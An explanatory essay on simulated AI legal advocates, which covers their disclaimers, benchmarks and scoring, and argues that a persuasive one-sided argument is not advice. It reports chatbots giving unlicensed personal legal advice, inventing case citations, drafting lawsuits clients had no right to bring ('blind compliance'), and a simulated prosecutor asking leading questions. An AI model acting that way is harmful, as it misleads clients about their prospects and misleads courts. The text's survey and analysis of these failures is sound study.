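# Human oversight of AI legal assistants and why simulated advocates should not give formal legal advice

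## The position and the background it needs

AI legal assistants are programs that research the law, draft documents and argue. Some are simulated advocates. A researcher or teacher gives the program one side of a dispute, and it argues that side in a practice trial against another program or a person who wants practice. In a court simulation, a group of programs plays the judge, lawyers and parties. Law schools and law firms have long run mock hearings with human players, which take time and money. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can cheaply play everyone but the trainee.

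Developers of AI legal assistants often attach a warning to them. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated Chinese civil court in which two software lawyers argue a thousand cases and keep notes on what they learn. The ethics statement in the paper's revised version limits the system to legal training and research, which excludes replacing lawyers or deciding cases. According to the statement, nobody should use the system's learned strategies to build deceptive arguments, and qualified legal professionals must review its output before any practical application. Without that oversight, the output does not count as formal legal advice, meaning advice from someone who is licensed to give it and accountable for it. Chen and colleagues state this position in a few sentences and do not argue for it.

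### A warning and its copies

Other builders adopted versions of this warning. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents J1-ENVS, a set of simulated Chinese legal settings for testing models. Its ethics statement repeats AgentCourt's almost word for word but omits the phrases about manipulation and direct use in court proceedings. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents WitnessSim, a simulated witness for lawyers practising depositions, the sessions before trial in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath. The paper states that its methods should "support, not substitute for, the judgment of qualified legal professionals", but does not mention legal advice or deceiving courts.

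This warning is a loose convention that builders follow unevenly. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists AgentCourt among the early courtroom simulators, and several of its successors carry no such warning. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), which presents a simulated criminal court called SimCourt, suggests that such agents can outperform human practitioners at certain tasks, and it has no ethics statement. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ends with only a declaration of competing interests. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which simulates the questions of US Supreme Court justices, has no disclaimer in its body, although its stated aim of helping human lawyers improve their own arguments amounts to much the same thing. Publication rules may explain part of this variation, since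 the machine-learning conference where WitnessSim appeared asks for an impact statement.

Warnings are more common than reasons for them. Vetticaden and colleagues give one reason in passing, that legal errors can affect due process, client outcomes and access to justice. The fullest case comes from a neighbouring field, in *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for tools that help lawyers write briefs (written arguments filed with a court). It treats overreliance as a documented problem and cites the attorney who submitted fake cases that ChatGPT had made up. It also warns that a persuasive model could lead a lawyer to write a brief that misleads the judge, which would breach the professional duty of honesty. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) argues that studies of moot courts, law-school assessment and professional assistance test different users on different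 tasks, so nobody should generalize from them to legal advice that a machine gives on its own.

These are reasons to check the output and to worry about deceit, but they do not show that an advocate's output is something other than advice, or that the checking works.

The warnings also don't quite match the work. "Training" in AgentCourt mainly means training software. The thousand cases are meant to make the simulated lawyers better at legal tasks, and in the 2024 version Chen and colleagues conclude that the system holds promise as a "robust legal auxiliary tool". Jia and colleagues score models on consultations with members of the public and on drafting a plaintiff's complaint, which is ordinary legal work. If a simulated lawyer improves with practice, somebody will want to use it on a real case, and a warning at the end of a paper does nothing to prevent that.

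### Language models and invented cases

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it gives high probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Further training on examples and ratings turns the program into a system that follows instructions. Current systems can also search databases and work through long tasks.

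*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott et al., 2026) shows how much chatbot output has changed by comparing three OpenAI models' responses to one question. The question was whether an employee who shouts "I resign, effective immediately" during an argument with a manager and leaves the building has resigned. GPT-2, from 2019, produced irrelevant text about ten years at the company and the pleasure of working with family. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, produced a notice that it was not a lawyer, followed by general information. GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, produced an answer that assumed the employee was in California and said the employer "may very likely" treat the words as an immediate resignation. That last answer applies the law to one person's situation, which is roughly the line between legal information and legal advice.

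The example is typical. Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of responses from 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026 as containing the kind of advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and the newer models gave it significantly more often. Simulated advocates run on similar general-purpose models, so the disclaimers in the research papers cover a technology that already gives legal advice routinely in its consumer form.

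A developer turns a model into an advocate by writing instructions that give it a role, the facts and a side to argue. The same model will argue either side. In the main experiment in Chen, Li and colleagues' simulated civil court, Qwen3.5-27B argues for both the plaintiff and the defendant.

The basic procedure does not check a sentence against the facts before the program prints it. A hallucination is content that a model invents and presents as real, and law is unusually exposed to it because legal citations have a rigid form. A US case citation consists of party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model that has processed thousands of them can fill in the form with names and numbers that match no case, and the result looks exactly like a real citation. Developers reduce the problem by letting the model search a collection of reference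 texts. The same simulated civil court can search more than 17,000 Chinese legal provisions, and the software adds what it finds to the text from which the model works. This helps prevent invention but does less to stop the model from applying a real statute wrongly.

Lawyers and test builders have concentrated on fake citations, perhaps because they are embarrassing and easy to prove. Four attorneys who read a sample of the chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues instead criticized the chatbots for failing to ask for essential facts and still inviting people to rely on their answers. A reviewer who only checks citations would miss these failures.

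### What an advocate is for

In the United States and other common-law countries, a trial is adversarial. Each side has an advocate, who decides what evidence to offer, questions the witnesses, attacks the other side's account and argues for the reading of the law that favors the client. The judge enforces the rules and settles questions of law, and either the judge or a jury decides what happened. An appeal normally has no witnesses, and the judges use the hearing to question the advocates about the record and the weak points of their arguments. A moot court is a rehearsal for that questioning.

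A Chinese civil judge takes a larger part in the proceedings. In the procedure that Chen, Li and colleagues reproduce, the judge identifies the disputed issues after both parties have stated their positions, can inquire further if key facts are unclear, and may organize extra debate on unresolved issues. The judge still works from the opposing accounts that the parties supply.

Under either system an advocate can be one-sided, because an opponent will answer and a third person will decide. The advocate need not believe the case. If only the client hears the same speech, outside the courtroom, neither correction is available. The speech is useful in court as one side of an argument, but to the client it looks like a complete and flattering assessment of their prospects.

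Human lawyers are advisers and officers of the court as well as advocates, and those other roles matter a good deal here. Suppose the employee who shouted "I resign" wants to sue for wrongful dismissal, but sent an email that evening confirming that she had quit. As her adviser, the lawyer tells her in private that the email will probably defeat the claim and that she should take the employer's offer. If she sues anyway, the same lawyer, as her advocate, argues that words shouted in a quarrel are not a resignation and that she was still upset when she wrote the email. As an officer of the court, the lawyer also owes duties to the justice system, and so may not tell the judge that there was no email or cite a case that does not exist.

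The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the template for most US states' ethics codes, make the same lawyer responsible for advising the client and arguing the case. The lawyer owes the client candid advice and owes the court a duty of candour, which means making no false statements to it and correcting any already made. These duties are in tension because a lawyer who has told a client that her case is weak must still present it to the court as strong, without lying. The profession manages this tension by giving both roles to someone who can lose their licence for misconduct.

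A simulated advocate does only the arguing part of an advocate's job. Its instructions give it a side and a set of facts, but no client it must warn and no bar authority it answers to. Adding "be candid with the court" to the instructions would change the text it produces without making anyone responsible for that text.

### Three claims in one paragraph

The AgentCourt statement combines three claims that need to be treated separately. The advice claim is that a simulated advocate's output is not legal advice. The review claim is that a qualified lawyer must check the output before anyone relies on it in a real matter. The candour claim is that nobody may use the output to mislead a court.

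Jia and colleagues write that responses should not count as formal legal advice "without proper human oversight", which suggests that oversight turns them into formal advice. In a sense it can. If the employee's lawyer reads a machine's draft, agrees with it and sends it to her as a recommendation, the draft becomes formal legal advice because the lawyer has adopted it. If the lawyer only checks the draft's argument for errors, it is still an argument and not advice.

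Each claim can be true when another is false. Suppose a system's briefs contained fewer mistakes than a careful lawyer's. Its brief for the employee would still argue one side and give no opinion on whether she should sue, so the advice claim would hold. The review claim would be in doubt, because review is needed largely to catch errors. If a chatbot instead told her to turn down the settlement, that would be advice in any ordinary sense, which would strengthen the case for having a lawyer review it.

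Candour is also separate from review. A lawyer can check a brief, notice a false sentence and file it anyway, and a brief that no lawyer has seen can be accurate throughout.

The candour claim should also be narrowed to forbid only putting falsehoods before a real judge. Jia and colleagues rule out "generating deceptive legal arguments" as a misuse, which taken literally would forbid some of the best training material. Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed statements for advocates to test whether simulated justices would catch them. The ten types of flaw include misstated facts, misstated law and misquoted justices. WitnessSim has an "inventive" witness who fills gaps in memory by making things up, so that lawyers can practise dealing with it. No court hears any of this, and everyone involved knows that it is an exercise.

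Each claim depends on different evidence. The advice claim depends on what advice is and how the law defines it, and error rates cannot settle it. Professional rules and court decisions largely settle the candour claim in principle, but it is harder to decide where forceful argument becomes deception. The review claim depends most on facts, particularly how often models err and how often lawyers notice. It also assumes that a lawyer is available to check the output, but many people with a legal problem do not have access to one.

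## How simulated advocates are built and scored

Developers of simulated advocates have to choose how to measure improvement. AgentCourt mainly counted won arguments. Later teams measured correct court procedure or agreement with a real judge's decision. None of these measures shows whether a client would be better off following the output, which is how most people would judge legal advice.

### A trial in AgentCourt

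AgentCourt runs six agents on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions. They play two lawyers, a judge, a clerk, a plaintiff and a defendant. Chen, Fan and colleagues started with 10,000 published civil judgments and kept the 1,389 that recorded both the plaintiff's claims and the defendant's answer. Removing near-duplicates left 1,000 cases from courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. A second language model turned each case into an anonymized complaint and defence statement, which together make up the whole case file.

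Every trial follows the same order:

1. The clerk announces the rules of the court, and the judge opens the session and checks who is present.
2. The lawyers state the claim and the defence.
3. The judge picks out the points in dispute.
4. The lawyers debate those points over several rounds.
5. The judge rules, and the clerk files the record.

The software assigns the lawyers to sides at random, so each one practises as both plaintiff's and defendant's counsel. The thousand trials took seven days.

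Before each speech, a lawyer agent decides whether to look up statutes, notes on earlier debates or summaries of earlier cases. It writes a search query for each and uses the results. The instructions for the speech are to avoid repetition, answer the opponent's latest point and vary the wording, which is sensible advice for a debater. They also include introducing new supporting evidence when possible, which is odd when the file consists of two documents. A human lawyer could ask the client for more, but the simulated client has nothing more to give, so the model can either find a new use for what is already in the file or make something up.

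### What the lawyers learn

Each lawyer agent learns after the verdict by reviewing the trial and adding notes to three stores, which start empty. The model itself is not retrained. The statute store holds the provisions that came up in the trial and others that the model identifies as relevant during the review. The experience store holds lessons about debating from the lawyer's own performance and the opponent's. The case store holds a short summary of each dispute with its type, a few keywords, "quick reaction points" and possible lines of response.

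Chen, Fan and colleagues write the update as

K(t+1) = f(K(t), G(t))

Here K(t) stands for the contents of the three stores before a trial, G(t) for the dialogue of that trial, and K(t+1) for the contents afterwards. In words, the new notes are the old notes revised in light of the latest argument. The function f is a series of prompts to the language model rather than a formula a reader could calculate, so what the lawyers learn depends on the instructions in those prompts.

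The scoring mostly measures persuasion. After a trial, the model lists the legal provisions its side cited and scores each for relevance to the issue, persuasiveness, the effectiveness of the opponent's response and overall impact. It then scores the opponent's citations for professional selection, logic and expression, and notes what is worth copying. None of these scores covers whether a provision is still in force or whether the lawyer described it correctly. A misquoted article that the other side failed to challenge could score well and go into the notes for the next case.

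The formula's only inputs are the old notes and the simulated dialogue, so the real court's decision in the same dispute is never used to correct the lawyers. The simulated judge provides little correction either, because only the lawyers have access to the stores. The judge therefore has no more experience after a thousand trials than it had at the first.

### Winning the exchange

To test the result, Chen, Fan and colleagues had legal professionals from a leading law firm assess 40 debates. The practised agent represented the plaintiff in half of them and the defendant in the other half. The cases covered contracts, torts, family matters and property. The assessors recorded a win, tie or loss on each of three qualities: agility in answering the other side, professional knowledge and logical rigor.

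The practised agent won 70% of comparisons on both agility and knowledge against a version of GPT-4o-mini that could search the case database but had not practised. It won 75% on knowledge against GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model at the time. These results are good, but the sample is small. Seventy percent is 28 of 40 cases, and chance alone could move that figure by about 14 percentage points either way. The benefit of further practice also diminished. On knowledge, the agent with 1,000 trials won 80% of comparisons with a 200-trial version but only 52.5% with a 500-trial version.

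The second test, CourtBench, has 124 multiple-choice questions. Each gives the background to a case and the exchanges so far, and the model picks the best of several responses.

| Model | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini after 1,000 trials | 80 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with database search | 72 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 52.4% |

Practice brought a cheap model to within two questions of an expensive one. Database search alone produced seven of the 15 extra correct answers, so the mock trials account for only part of the gain. GPT-4o-mini may have had some advantage on the test because it also drafted the questions, which senior lawyers then checked and refined, and automatically graded the debates.

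One competitor, the specialized legal model ChatLaw-33B, answered only one question correctly. Guessing among four options would have produced about 31 correct answers, so the score is a poor measure of its legal knowledge. Chen, Fan and colleagues report that the model often failed to produce a valid response in courtroom dialogue.

Both tests reward skill in debate, and a skilled debater can win either side of a case. In a cargo dispute that the paper reproduces, the practised agent won both as the plaintiff's lawyer and as the defendant's.

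### Following the procedure

Later systems emphasize the rest of the trial more. They differ a good deal in what they simulate and in their measures of success.

| System | What it simulates | Test material | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCourt (2025) | Chinese criminal trials | 200 written cases and 20 recorded trials | Closeness to the real sentence; experts' preference between simulated and real participants |
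| J1-ENVS (2025) | Consultation, drafting, and civil and criminal trials | 508 cases | Completion of required steps; match with reference answers and judgments |
| Civil court simulation (2026) | Chinese civil trials | 100 cases | An AI grader's comparison with the real judgment |

In SimCourt, agents play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer in a trial with five stages: preparation, investigation, evidence, debate and final statement. Each agent has a description of its role and a memory that summarises earlier stages. The main participants also prepare a strategy before the trial and revise it after each stage. They can search more than 55,000 legal provisions and look for similar cases.

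*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* makes the boldest claim for any of these systems. Three legal experts compared transcripts of 20 simulated trials with those of the real trials of the same cases, without knowing which was which. Overall, they preferred the simulated prosecutor and defence attorney in all 20 cases and the simulated judge in 19.

The experts' comparison on paper put the human lawyers at a disadvantage, because a language model produces finished prose while the human transcripts record people speaking in court. Real participants also have reasons to be brief, for example when the defendant has already confessed.

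The simulation did worst on the legality of its own proceedings. The experts preferred the simulation in eight cases on whether the prosecutor questioned the defendant lawfully, preferred the human in three and called nine a draw. On the judge's control over the legality of cross-examination, they preferred the simulation in eleven cases and the human in three, and called six a draw. In one drug case, the simulated prosecutor asked the defendant a leading question about letting three people use drugs in his bedroom, while the real prosecutor asked whether his earlier statements were true. The real judge had the bailiff show the defendant his signed statement and later ruled on the evidence, but the simulated judge did neither.

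Models look worse on J1-ENVS because it scores them against a list of required steps instead of asking experts which transcript they prefer. The model under test plays a legal trainee who answers questions from the public, then a lawyer who drafts a complaint or a defence, and finally a judge who runs a trial. The drafting scores are therefore closer to measuring an advocate's work than the courtroom scores, which measure judging. Other agents play the public and the parties, with personalities that affect how they talk.

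Jia and colleagues tested 17 models, and none reached 60% overall. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, averaged 62.3 on outcomes and 50.2 on process, which includes document format, trial steps, legal reasoning and citations. Every model did worse on process than on outcomes. In the trials, the most common failure was never reaching the final objective.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LawThinker*, conclude that exchanges of argument are relatively easy to generate. They ran the same tests with several methods, including their own, which checks each piece of law the model looks up before the model can use it. Every method completed more than half of the debate stage, but most methods other than theirs completed less than a quarter of the preparation and investigation stages, where the court establishes who is present, what happened and what the evidence is. A fluent courtroom debate is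 therefore poor evidence that a system can do the preparation and investigation on which the case depends.

Newer simulators look more like real litigation. *LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) connects the stages of a case from the first consultation to the appeal, so a mistake in the complaint carries over into the trial. On average, 217 evaluators with legal backgrounds rated the simulated stages 8.96 out of 10 for authenticity. That rating supports using the system for research and practice, but it doesn't show that the simulated lawyers give their clients good advice, because a realistic trial can still be one that the client should have avoided.

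### Matching a past judgment

A real judgment is a firmer standard than an expert's preference. SimCourt's developers compared the simulated judge's sentences with the actual ones in 200 criminal cases. For prison terms, they divided the difference between the two sentences by the real one. This relative error averaged 0.35, which would be three and a half months on a ten-month sentence.

The trial itself seemed to help. When the developers removed the courtroom stages and kept the rest of the system, the error rose to 0.413. Accuracy fell from 73% to 50.5% on whether the defendant would receive probation, and from 83.5% to 68% on whether there would be a fine.

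More argument alone does not guarantee more accurate predictions, however. AgentCourt's method had produced better debaters, and the developers also ran it on these cases with the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, and the same search tools. Its error on prison terms was 0.464, slightly worse than the 0.445 that DeepSeek-V3 achieved by predicting the sentence directly. The comparison is a little unfair because AgentCourt was designed for civil disputes.

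Civil judgments are harder to score because they can involve several parties, claims and sums of money. Chen, Li and colleagues had a language model, Kimi-K2.5, compare each simulated judgment with the real one and give five marks. The total score is a weighted average:

S = 0.35 × conclusion + 0.25 × amounts + 0.20 × liability + 0.10 × legal basis + 0.10 × handling of multiple parties and claims

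They compared a model that wrote a judgment directly from the facts with the same model acting as judge after a simulated trial.

| Model acting as judge | Directly from the facts | After a simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 5.11 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek | 4.68 | 5.03 |
| GLM | 4.98 | 5.31 |

The paper gives no maximum score, so these numbers are useful only for comparison. The gains are consistent but small, and in the Kimi row the same model both wrote and graded the judgments. With Kimi as judge, the simulation helped mainly in deciding who was liable. It barely changed the score for amounts of money, and the score for the overall conclusion fell slightly. The study included no human lawyers or judges, so it cannot show whether the simulated participants perform worse than real ones.

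In a further experiment on 30 cases, Chen, Li and colleagues strengthened the instructions for one party and left the facts and the law unchanged. A stronger plaintiff raised the total score from 5.47 to 5.82, and a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. Their explanation is that a clear plaintiff makes the claims and remedies easier for the judge to organize. Plaintiffs may also have won most of the real cases, in which case any push in their favor would bring the simulated result closer to the real one. Under either explanation, the quality of the advocacy changed the judgment, so a prediction about a real case from such a system would depend partly on how well it happened to argue each side.

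A matching result can also hide bad legal reasoning. Yang and colleagues give the example of a man who learns that a child he has supported is not his and asks whether he can recover the money. A model without the checking step correctly answered yes, but it relied on Article 985 of China's Civil Code, which does not apply, instead of the proper basis, Article 122. A test that scored only the answer would have missed the mistake, and a lawyer who copied the reasoning into a brief would have cited the wrong article.

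### What newer models score

AgentCourt's results come from 2024 models and are now badly out of date. The closest newer comparison is *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese legal practice. It has 850 questions on consultation, case analysis and drafting, with about 12,500 marking points written by legal experts. GPT-4o, which narrowly beat AgentCourt's practised agent on CourtBench, scored 35.8%, the lowest of the 24 models. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored 69.7%. The gap was wider on drafting, where GPT-4o scored 17.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 68.6%.

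The two tests measure different things, so these figures don't convert to CourtBench scores. But a developer who rebuilt AgentCourt in 2026 would start with a much better lawyer agent than Chen, Fan and colleagues had after a thousand trials. Models released since GPT-5.2 have probably widened the gap.

In *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe TALA, a later system that also learns from earlier cases by keeping notes, without retraining the model. It has two safeguards that AgentCourt lacks. TALA rewrites old notes to fit the facts of the new case, because two cases about the same offence may involve quite different evidence. It also checks each statement against a list of requirements for the speaker's role and revises any that fail.

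On the J1-ENVS tests, these changes improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, much more at formatting legal documents than at helping someone with a legal problem. Its score for formatting complaints correctly rose from 7.5 to 98.0. Its score for matching civil judgments rose from 2.9 to 23.5, and its score for consultations with the public rose from 26.7 to 36.5.

These scores are not comparable across papers, even when the test and the model have the same names. Without any added method, Qwen3-8B scored about 46 on consultation in Jia and colleagues' results, 40.3 in Yang and colleagues' and 26.7 in Chen, Niu and colleagues'. Differences in the simulated clients or in the grading could explain the gaps.

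### Whether the client is better off

Some tests do examine advice. The consultation tasks in PLawBench leave out important facts, and a model earns marks by asking for them. *DLawBench* (2026) examines how the way a client tells the story affects the consultation. These tests are more relevant to clients than a courtroom debate is, because a lawyer who misses a fact will probably give bad advice.

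PLawBench also showed that models tended to draft whatever lawsuit the client requested, even if the client had no right to bring it or had chosen the wrong court. Shi and colleagues call this "blind compliance". A good lawyer would have objected before writing the complaint. A debate would not reveal this failure, because although an opponent in a simulated trial might exploit the mistake, by then the client has already sued.

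That kind of advice is hard to reward in AgentCourt, SimCourt, LegalWorld and the 2026 civil simulation because these court simulators all use cases that ended in a judgment. People who settled early, dropped a weak claim or decided not to sue are missing from the data. LegalWorld includes only disputes that went through a full appeal. It takes the decision to appeal from the court record, so the simulated client and lawyer don't make it.

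During the consultation in LegalWorld, a lawyer agent could tell the employee who shouted "I resign" that her best option was to accept her employer's offer, but the case would still go to trial. Some simulators allow the parties to reach an agreement. J1-ENVS includes a mediation stage in its civil trials, and *LLM Agents in Law* describes AgentMediation, which simulates the mediation of civil disputes. But AgentMediation's experiments revealed "surface consensus" as one pattern, and such an agreement may not be good for either party.

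One of SimCourt's own examples shows how a better argument can fail to produce a better result for the client. A man had surrendered to the police with an illegal gun, and the prosecutor recommended ten months in prison. His real lawyer briefly listed the mitigating facts, accepted the recommendation and asked for probation. The simulated lawyer called the sentence too harsh, cited a psychiatric evaluation and argued for no more than six months, possibly with probation. The SimCourt paper presents this as a case where the simulation outperformed the human.

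The simulated advocate probably gave a better speech than the real lawyer, but it is much less clear whether that speech would have served the defendant better. The real lawyer may have judged that agreeing with the prosecutor was the safest way to keep the defendant out of prison, and a longer sentence on probation may be preferable to a shorter one in prison. The experts' 30 criteria include the logic of the defence, the rebuttal of evidence and awareness of the defendant's rights, but not the outcome for the defendant.

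LegalWorld already records each simulated client's goals and bottom line, so researchers could score whether the client achieved them, after subtracting the cost of the lawsuit and comparing the result with any settlement on offer. That score would still depend on a simulated judge. To find out whether the advice helps real people, researchers would have to follow clients who acted on it and compare them with similar clients who did not.

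## Why arguing a side is not advising a client

Without a study that follows real clients, the claim that simulated advocates should not give formal legal advice has to rest on what advice is and on how closely an argument's persuasiveness matches the strength of the case.

### Information, advice and representation

Legal information describes the law in general terms. Legal advice applies the law to a particular person's situation and recommends a course of action. Representation is acting for someone in dealings with others, for example by negotiating with an opponent, filing papers or speaking in court. Arguing a side is part of representation. Most legal work fits clearly into one of these categories, but chatbots produce a lot of text that is hard to classify.

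A chatbot can come very close to giving legal advice just by picking the right general rule. Suppose state law gives a landlord 21 days to return a deposit. A tenant writes that she moved out on March 1, that it is now April 10, and that she hasn't received her deposit, and asks how long the landlord had. If the chatbot states only the rule, it has still given information, although she can work out from it that the landlord is late. If it adds that the landlord is late and that she should file in small claims court, it has given advice.

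A draft document is harder to classify. Suppose the employee who shouted "I resign" asks a program to draft a complaint alleging wrongful dismissal. The draft doesn't explicitly recommend anything to her, but it contains choices about which claim to bring, which court to use and how much to demand. If she files it, she acts on those choices just as she would on a lawyer's recommendations. So when models in PLawBench readily drafted whatever lawsuit the client requested, they failed at advising as well as drafting. If the program also filed the complaint and negotiated with the employer, it would be doing the work of a representative.

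In a practice trial, a simulated advocate argues that an employee never resigned. The speech applies the law to particular facts, so it is more than information. But it is not advice, because it asks a judge to do something and recommends nothing to the employee, and nobody in the exercise has a real representative. If the employee reads the transcript at home, though, she will probably treat it as an opinion on her chances. The content of the speech supports the claim that it is not advice, but that claim is less secure when applied to how people will use the speech, which the developer only partly controls.

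The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?* describes six online workshops on these boundaries, held when chatbots were much weaker and the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The 20 legal experts who took part included practising lawyers from the United States and the United Kingdom, law professors and two law students. They discussed questions adapted from a Reddit legal forum and sample replies in the style of GPT-3, which included refusals, specific answers and follow-up questions.

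The experts largely accepted general information in the form "if this, then that" but wanted to leave personal recommendations to professionals. One participant thought a chatbot should refuse to answer "could I win a lawsuit". Besides accuracy, the experts worried that a chatbot has none of the ethical duties that bind lawyers and could help both sides of the same dispute. They also worried about facts that users would not think to mention. One expert gave the example of a drunk-driving charge against someone with DACA status, a US protection from deportation for people who arrived as children. A plea bargain that suits a citizen could get that person deported, and the expert thought it unrealistic to expect a chatbot to ask about immigration status.

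The study no longer describes what chatbots do. Escher and colleagues' audit found that chatbots routinely give the personal advice that these experts wanted them to withhold. But the experts did identify the right question, because a client needs to know whether she could win before she sues.

### Two rules for the same lawyer

The American Bar Association's Model Rules set different standards for advising and arguing. Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer representing a client to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. That advice may address moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as the law. The comment adds that the client has a right to an honest assessment, and that the lawyer should not withhold advice because the client will dislike it.

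Rule 3.1 sets a much lower bar for arguments. A lawyer may bring or defend a case, or contest an issue in it, if there is a non-frivolous basis in law and fact for doing so. A good-faith argument for changing the law is enough. According to the comment, a position is not frivolous just because the lawyer expects it to lose. Criminal defence lawyers have even more freedom, since they may make the prosecution prove every element of the offence without offering a competing account.

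Rule 3.1 allows an employee's lawyer to argue that words shouted in a quarrel are not a resignation, even if the lawyer thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of succeeding. Rule 2.1 requires the lawyer to tell the employee that estimate.

Neither rule binds a program, but developers have mostly built and tested simulated advocates to argue a side, the job described in Rule 3.1, sometimes without holding their arguments to the rule's minimum standard. For example, AgentCourt's guidelines for a speech don't include an instruction for the lawyer agent to drop a hopeless point.

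### The argument in steps

The case for the advice claim can be set out in four steps:

1. Advice on whether to sue, settle or stop must estimate how the case will go and weigh the likely result against the client's other interests.
2. A simulated advocate receives its side along with the facts, and its developers reward it for persuading.
3. A system built in this way can produce a convincing argument nearly as often for a bad claim as for a good one.
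4. A convincing argument from such a system therefore says little about what the client should do.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. The description of simulated advocates fits AgentCourt closely, but is less apt for simulations that developers score as a whole against real judgments.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is a factual claim and could be false. The conclusion depends on how often a bad claim can be made to look good. If listeners always saw through arguments for bad claims, a client could safely rely on whichever argument convinced her.

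### One shipping dispute, two verdicts

In AgentCourt, Chen and colleagues had their most practised agent argue each side of a freight dispute in turn against GPT-4o-mini, the same model without the practice. A cargo owner alleged that two companies acting as its freight agents had told the carrier to release a shipment against the owner's instructions. The owner claimed USD 27,509.40 for the loss, 5,000 yuan in travel expenses and the costs of the case.

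As the plaintiff's lawyer, the practised agent won the full USD 27,509.40 plus costs, losing only the claim for travel expenses. As the defendants' lawyer, it defeated every claim, and the judge ordered the plaintiff to pay the costs.

The two trials concerned the same dispute, but their judgments contradict each other on basic points. In the first trial, the simulated judge found that purchase orders and agency contracts proved a contract between the parties. In the second, it found that the plaintiff's contract was with another company and did not cover the defendants, and that the documents did not prove the defendants had caused the loss.

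Chen and colleagues present the agent's wins on both sides as a sign of balanced ability, which is fair if the aim is to train a debater. The cargo owner would see it differently, because the agent's speech for the plaintiff would have encouraged the owner to sue, even though the same agent argued the other side just as successfully.

The example shows that step 3 can hold, but not how often. The opponent was weaker in both trials. In the round the paper reproduces, GPT-4o-mini's defence concentrated on the travel expenses, the only item it defeated. A competent opponent would have attacked the contract. The judge was another copy of GPT-4o-mini, and the developers chose the case as an illustration. They report only one trial for each assignment of sides, so some of the difference could be chance.

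### How much the advocate changes the result

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures the effect in a larger experiment, using 15 disputes from appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, which were different models or the same model with different amounts of reasoning, decided the disputes after reading one argument for each party.

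The software assigned the advocates to sides at random. If only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that result for each pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates, and n is the number of trials between them. A value of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won. Each judge's average over all the pairs was between about 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won from 63% to more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

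Simply reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and in 58% with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

The merits still mattered, since nearly all the judge set-ups significantly favored the same party in more than half of the disputes, whoever was arguing. These were also hard appeals, where good advocacy ought to make a difference, and an absurd claim would presumably be harder to argue successfully. Step 3 is therefore more plausible for contestable claims than for hopeless ones, but contestable claims are the ones on which people most need advice.

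Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. An argument that persuades a simulated judge may therefore not persuade a real one.

### What a convincing argument is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what a client can learn from an advocate that is good at arguing anything. Suppose that 30% of claims like the employee's would win at trial, and that a tool produces a convincing argument for 90% of those claims and 80% of the rest.

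Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 are good, and the tool argues 270 of them convincingly. The other 700 are bad, and it argues 560 of those convincingly. That makes 830 convincing arguments, of which 270 support good claims:

P(good | convincing) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.325

After reading an excellent argument for her claim, the employee should raise her estimate from 30% to about 32.5%. The size of that increase depends on the ratio of the 90% figure to the 80% figure. A tool can therefore become less informative as it becomes more persuasive, as the second row below shows. The last row shows an adviser who tries to say which claims are good and is right 80% of the time.

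| Source | Good claims it supports | Bad claims it supports | Chance that a supported claim is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate tool | 90% | 80% | 32.5% |
| More persuasive advocate tool | 99% | 95% | 30.9% |
| Candid adviser | 80% | 20% | 63.2% |

These rates are invented, and the real ones depend on both the reader and the tool. An experienced employment lawyer would reject more of the bad arguments, so she would learn more from finding an argument convincing. A person with no legal training may find nearly all the bad arguments convincing, and would then learn almost nothing from being convinced.

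The tool's failures are more informative than its successes. If it cannot argue convincingly for the employee, the chance that her claim is good falls from 30% to about 18%, because only 30 of the 170 claims it cannot argue convincingly are good.

Even a reliable estimate of her chances would not settle what she should do. Suppose winning would bring her $50,000, suing would cost her $20,000 whatever the result, and the employer offers $15,000 now. If p is her chance of winning, suing is worth more than the offer only when

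50,000p − 20,000 > 15,000

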